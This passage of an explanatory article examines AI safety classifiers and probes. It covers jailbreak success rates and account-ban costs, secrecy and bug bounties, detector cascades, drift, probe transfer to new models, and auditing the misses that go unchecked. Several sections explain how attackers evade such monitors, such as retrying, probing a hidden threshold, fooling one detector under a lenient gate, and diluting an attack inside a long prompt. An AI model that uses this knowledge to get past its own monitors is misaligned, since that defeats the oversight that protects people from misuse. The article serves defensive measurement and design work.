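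Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system in November.

### Making attempts expensive

With a wide safety margin, an attacker has to change a dangerous request much more to get it past the trigger. The right width depends on how much effort attackers will put in. A margin that discourages a bored teenager may do little against a criminal group that expects to earn millions, and widening it enough to stop the group could block most legitimate security work.

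Retries weaken any margin. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second.

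Account-level limits make those tries cost something. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the company bans an account after k failed attempts, and a new account costs A. If attempts are independent, the attacker's expected spending on accounts is

A / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the company bans an account after five failures, each account has about a 6.8% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 15 accounts on average. At $2 per account, that is about $30, which would deter almost nobody. If each account needs a verified identity that costs $500 to fake, the total is about $7,300. The limit therefore depends on how well the company controls new accounts. It also depends on whether the company notices failed attempts, since an attacker can practice freely on anything it doesn't record. This is one reason Anthropic retains Fable traffic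 for 30 days.

The cost of getting past safeguards differs greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests by the research group FAR.AI, which estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Getting past the safeguards cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. An attacker who can get the help they need from Grok or Gemini has no reason to spend more on Fable.

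A model that withstands one test isn't necessarily secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone later found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. It also reports that Russian cybercriminals, not only researchers and hobbyists, have already used jailbreaks.

### Secrecy and bounties

A company can try to keep its trigger's features and threshold secret so that attackers don't know what to change. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. On the review site, an outsider who knew only that the minimum was between 1 and 1,000 could find it with about ten test accounts by halving the range each time. A language model's classifier is far more complicated, but every visible block gives an attacker some information.

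Hiding the blocks as well would reveal less, but it would also create the kind of distrust that followed Anthropic's hidden safeguards. Secrecy is easier to justify for details that honest users don't need, such as the exact threshold. Anthropic publishes the kinds of cybersecurity work it intends to block, so users can plan and critics can object, but it doesn't publish the classifiers themselves.

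Bounties give people a reason to report the bypasses they find. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. A reward can persuade someone to report a bypass instead of publishing it for fame, but it is probably less than a criminal expects to earn from using one. Bounties therefore work best when honest researchers are likely to find bypasses before criminals do.

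Reporting a bypass is often harder than it should be. AI Frontiers criticizes companies for lacking reporting channels, imposing broad confidentiality agreements, and grading submissions by undisclosed criteria. A researcher who expects a long wait or a low grade may publish the bypass or contact the government instead. Anthropic has promised a team that monitors its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait, but the company will still grade reports of its own failures.

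### A second stage that reads a different signal

A second detector can force an attacker to fake two things instead of one, especially if it reads a different signal, such as the model's activations rather than the text. Whether it does depends on how the gate combines the two results.

Suppose fooling the text classifier costs an attacker $100 and fooling the probe costs $400. If either detector can block a request by itself, the attacker has to fool both and pays $500, or less if one trick works on both. If the gate blocks only when both detectors fire, the attacker only has to fool the text classifier and pays $100.

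In a cascade, the second stage normally runs only on what the first stage flags, so an attacker who evades the first stage evades both. The second stage helps against evasion only indirectly, by letting the developer make the first stage much more sensitive without blocking more people. A model's own refusals and a separate classifier, however, can each block a request independently, which is why overcoming Fable's refusals was not enough to get past its safeguards.

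Requiring every trigger to fire protects better against forced firing than accepting any one of them. A speaker that required both the wake phrase and its owner's voice would have ignored the actor in the Burger King ad, whose wake phrase would have been enough to activate a speaker that accepted either.

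## Drift, and estimating what a trigger misses

A trigger can get worse even if nobody tries to game it. Developers measure its error rates with particular inputs, rules and models, all of which change. They usually notice when false alarms increase, because users complain and flagged inputs often get a second check. An increase in misses can go unnoticed for months, because nobody looks at the inputs the trigger lets through.

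### Four kinds of drift

The inputs to a trigger can change. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, and a detector trained on older ones may not recognize them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on later prompts without updating it. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, can change. Suppose another company tightens its safeguards and some attackers move to a chatbot whose classifier misses 7% of harmful requests. If the base rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and total traffic stays the same, the classifier misses ten times as many harmful requests, although its miss rate is still 7%. The share of alarms that are correct changes too, which is why *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, reports precision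 at several assumed base rates.

When a company narrows its rules on what counts as harmful, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026, a block that used to be correct can become a false alarm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested the opposite case, a new prohibition. The added rule forbids an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that hadn't been trained on this rule had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they had learned.

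Updating the guarded model can also change an activation probe's score for the same prompt, whereas a separate classifier that reads only the prompt would give the same score as before.

### Moving a probe to a new model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how much such updates matter. Tsatsos trained a linear probe on each of four open base models, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, one a chat model and the other a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in questions about killing a person and about killing a computer process.

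In the successors, the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts that Tsatsos hadn't used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

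In a simple geometric model, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts after a rotation by an angle θ, or 87% at 30 degrees. For the rotations measured on the reasoning models, this formula predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe measures activations along only one direction, so part of the rotation probably didn't affect its scores. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, and the size of the rotation was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

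An update may make the threshold wrong even if it doesn't change the ranking. For example, if the update adds 1 to every score, a threshold of 1.5 now flags everything that used to score above 0.5.

Tsatsos found a large mismatch of this kind between datasets. A probe threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which tended to get lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of those toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase. The probes were trained on only 450 prompts and read a single layer, so a production probe may do better.

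In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the false alarms. Their probes classified more than 98% of prompts correctly when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets. On two unseen datasets of harmful prompts, the probes caught at most 43% of the prompts, and in one case none. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the innocent versions. When the researchers paraphrased some of these, the probes cleared 83% to 100% of the paraphrases.

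The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in those datasets more than their content. Their harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, which made this shortcut easy to learn. Training on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones makes it harder to learn. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes, using questions such as how a well-known data breach had worked. Their preferred probe flagged 6.7% of a separate set of these harmless questions.

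### Which changes broke Google's probes

Most of the Gemini probes learned to recognize cyberattacks from short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The table compares the share of attacks that some of the probes missed in tests with the share that an instructed Gemini model missed.

| Detector | Attacks in very long prompts | Attacks built up over several turns | Attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
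| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| Preferred design | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to classify the prompt | 6% | 14% | 21% |

The linear probe has the same weakness as Anthropic's averaging probe, because a short attack barely changes the average of a long prompt. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can still outweigh the attack.

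Kramár and colleagues found two ways to fix this. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked best, but made training 22 times as expensive. The preferred design, which uses ten-token averages, did almost as well with no long prompts in its training data. Both fixes helped much less with the other two kinds of attack, even though the training data included multi-turn attacks.

The researchers also built a cascade from a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, it has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. The researchers estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are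 better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade like this helps against drift only if the drift makes the probe uncertain. If the probe confidently scores a long prompt containing an attack as harmless, the cascade doesn't send that prompt to Flash.

### Why a gate can't count its own misses

In most gates, only the inputs that the trigger flags get the more intensive check. The company can therefore learn which flags were false alarms, but not which unflagged inputs were harmful. A detection rate calculated from the checked inputs alone would always be 100%, because the trigger flagged every one of them.

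Medical researchers call this verification bias. A screening test often determines who gets a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the reliable test can be too invasive or expensive to use on everyone. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

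| Scan result | Patients | Patients with a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 of 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. The scan therefore detects only about 67 of an estimated 117 cancers, or 57%. The bias also makes false alarms look too common, because the scan seems to clear only 58% of healthy patients when the corrected figure is 91%. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unchecked patients generally inflates both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

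A single patient can change the corrected estimate substantially. The estimated detection rate would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer, 87% if one had, and 100% if none had. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

### Auditing the inputs that passed

To estimate its misses, a company has to check some of the inputs that its trigger didn't flag:

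1. Choose unflagged inputs at random and record each one's chance of selection.
2. Run the expensive check on them, or have a person read them.
3. Give each harmful input a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. An input with a one in 190 chance stands for 190 inputs.
4. Add up the weights to estimate the total number of misses.
5. Divide the number of harmful inputs that the trigger caught by the number caught plus the estimated number missed. This is the detection rate.
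6. Calculate a confidence interval, since the estimate may depend on very few cases.

In the earlier example of a two-stage cascade, the first stage flags about 50,000 of a million requests, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the company checks a sample of 5,000 from the 950,000 that the first stage passes. The sample will most likely contain no harmful requests, because only two of the 950,000 are harmful. If it contained one, the company would estimate 190 misses.

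But the company doesn't know that, and a clean sample doesn't rule out a low rate of harmful requests. If a share p of the passed requests is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 5,000 is (1 − p)^5,000, which is 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. In general, after n cases with no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three, for n above 30, to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication.

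Here, the trigger could have missed as many as 570 requests (0.06% of 950,000). Since it caught 98, its detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. To show that the trigger missed no more than ten, the company would have to check about 285,000 requests, or 30% of those the trigger passed.

The expensive check also makes mistakes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a language model to label daily samples of content. They warn that false alarms dominate when violations are rare. If the checker in the example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it will flag about five of the 5,000, and the company would then estimate 950 misses when there are two.

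If the checker detects a share r of harmful inputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a standard correction turns the measured share m into an estimate of the true one:

true share = (m − f) / (r − f)

This requires a very accurate value of f, because an error of 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate by about 95 requests. It is easier to have a person reread the few requests that the checker flags. But rereading those won't find the harmful requests that the checker misses, and a checker trained on the same examples as the trigger will probably miss many of the same requests as the trigger.

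### Sampling near the threshold

The company can find more misses with the same number of checks if it samples mostly from requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the trigger missed 100 harmful requests, 80 among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold and 20 among the other 930,000. A simple random sample of 5,000 would have only about a 41% chance of containing any of them. If the company instead checks 4,000 of the near-threshold requests and 1,000 of the others, it should find about 16 harmful ones in the first group. Because it checked one in five requests in that group, it would estimate 80 misses there, with a 95% interval of about 45 to 115.

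Pinterest does something similar every day. It gives each item a weight of

views × (risk score + a small constant)

and selects items in proportion to their weights. The constant ensures that every item has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The estimate doesn't depend on the risk scores being right, because it corrects for each item's known chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but its interval became 63% wider.

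The sampling can also favor high scores too strongly. In the example, each sampled request in the low-scoring group represents 930 requests. Finding one harmful request in that sample would raise the estimate from 80 misses to about 1,000. If the sample contained none, the upper limit for the group under the rule of three would still be about 2,800 misses. In Pinterest's simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the risk score instead of the score itself made the interval 2.9 times as wide.

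Drift can easily cause a trigger to give low scores to inputs it should catch, as when a probe averages its score over a long prompt and dilutes the signal from an attack. A company that audits only inputs with scores near the threshold would find few of these misses, so part of every audit should be a simple random sample.

### What an audit costs in privacy

An audit runs the full check on people who had not set off the trigger, which is a serious problem if that check is intrusive. To estimate how often a smart speaker misses its wake word, the manufacturer would have to record random moments of home life, which the wake word is supposed to prevent. Sampling near the threshold requires fewer recordings but is still intrusive. To an owner, it can look like the behavior of Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload sounds that had scored just below its threshold while its light was off.

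With a chatbot, 5,000 checks could mean that employees read 5,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless. If the company samples near the threshold, many of those conversations will belong to biologists and security staff, who already get most of the false alarms. Apple couldn't have audited its planned photo scan this way, because its servers couldn't decrypt matches from accounts below the threshold.

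Some companies leave the most private material out of their estimates. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate how often people see prohibited content, but its estimates don't include private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. For the rarest violations, Meta can give only an upper limit, even for the content it samples.

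Less intrusive options each have a gap. A company can ask for volunteers, but people planning an attack won't volunteer. It can have a model check most of the sample, as Pinterest does, and accept the model's errors. It can also test the trigger with its own inputs, such as recorded wake words or recent jailbreaks. This exposes nobody's data, but it measures only the kinds of misses the company has thought of.

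### Trial runs and alarms

Before a trigger starts blocking requests, a company can run it on live traffic and record what it would have blocked, as Anthropic did in December 2025. Test sets are a poor substitute for real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection, but on real traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

A trial run shows how often the trigger fires and, if people review the flagged requests, how many are false alarms. It doesn't show misses, because nobody checks the requests that pass. If an older trigger runs at the same time, the company can review the requests that only one of the two flagged, but it learns nothing about those that both let through. The trial also doesn't show how attackers will adapt, because it adds no new blocks for them to react to.

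Once the trigger is in use, the company can set an alarm on its escalation rate. With a million requests a day and a rate of 5%, chance alone would change the daily count of 50,000 by only a few hundred, so a jump to 55,000 would be a clear sign that the traffic, the guarded model or the trigger had changed. But if attackers learned to evade the trigger with all 98 of the harmful requests it used to catch each day, the count would fall by only 98, which is well within normal variation.

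Sandoval and Topcu make the same point about block rates and propose a different alarm. They train probes on the safety classifier's own activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and the alarm goes off when doubtful verdicts become more common. They tested it by gradually mixing a new category of harm into recorded traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but by then the new category made up a median of 11.5% of requests. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor that tracked the distribution of the classifier's scores detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later, and had no false alarms. Real attacks are usually far rarer than one request in nine, so these tests don't show that either monitor would notice them.

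In a separate experiment, the researchers labeled new examples and updated the probes after each alarm. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated system met their standard with at most 1,500 labels. But the standard allowed results up to five percentage points worse than before the drift, and the median improvement in detection was only 1.4 points, so many cases probably needed little repair. When the researchers introduced several new categories one after another, two set off no alarm. Audits ran only after an alarm, so the system had no way to confirm that those two categories were harmless.

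### Recalibration and retraining

If an audit shows that the error rates have changed, the simplest response is to move the threshold. Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so a company can easily find the threshold that flags, say, 0.1% of it. To learn how many attacks the new threshold catches, the company needs recent examples, which are much harder to get. For an activation probe, the company should recheck the threshold after every update to the guarded model, even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

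A trigger that can no longer separate harmful inputs from harmless ones needs retraining or a new design, because moving its threshold won't help. With a low enough threshold, the averaging probe would catch attacks in long prompts, but it would probably flag most harmless long prompts too.

Retraining usually requires new labels. Piet and colleagues avoided most of the labeling by retraining their detector every week on its own classifications. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The method works as long as new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If a jailbreak is completely new, the detector may label it harmless and then be retrained on that error.

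To find new jailbreaks, the researchers used a slower test. They separated the suspected jailbreak from the rest of the prompt, combined it with other questions known to be harmful, and checked whether a language model answered them. This test was less accurate overall, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector missed.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, 2026) describes a system that automates most of this process for the security company Sangfor. AI agents look for new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm in live traffic, write training examples, and retrain a small classifier. Adapting to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours manually. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by itself. Those 15 don't include any threats that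 both the agents and the staff missed.
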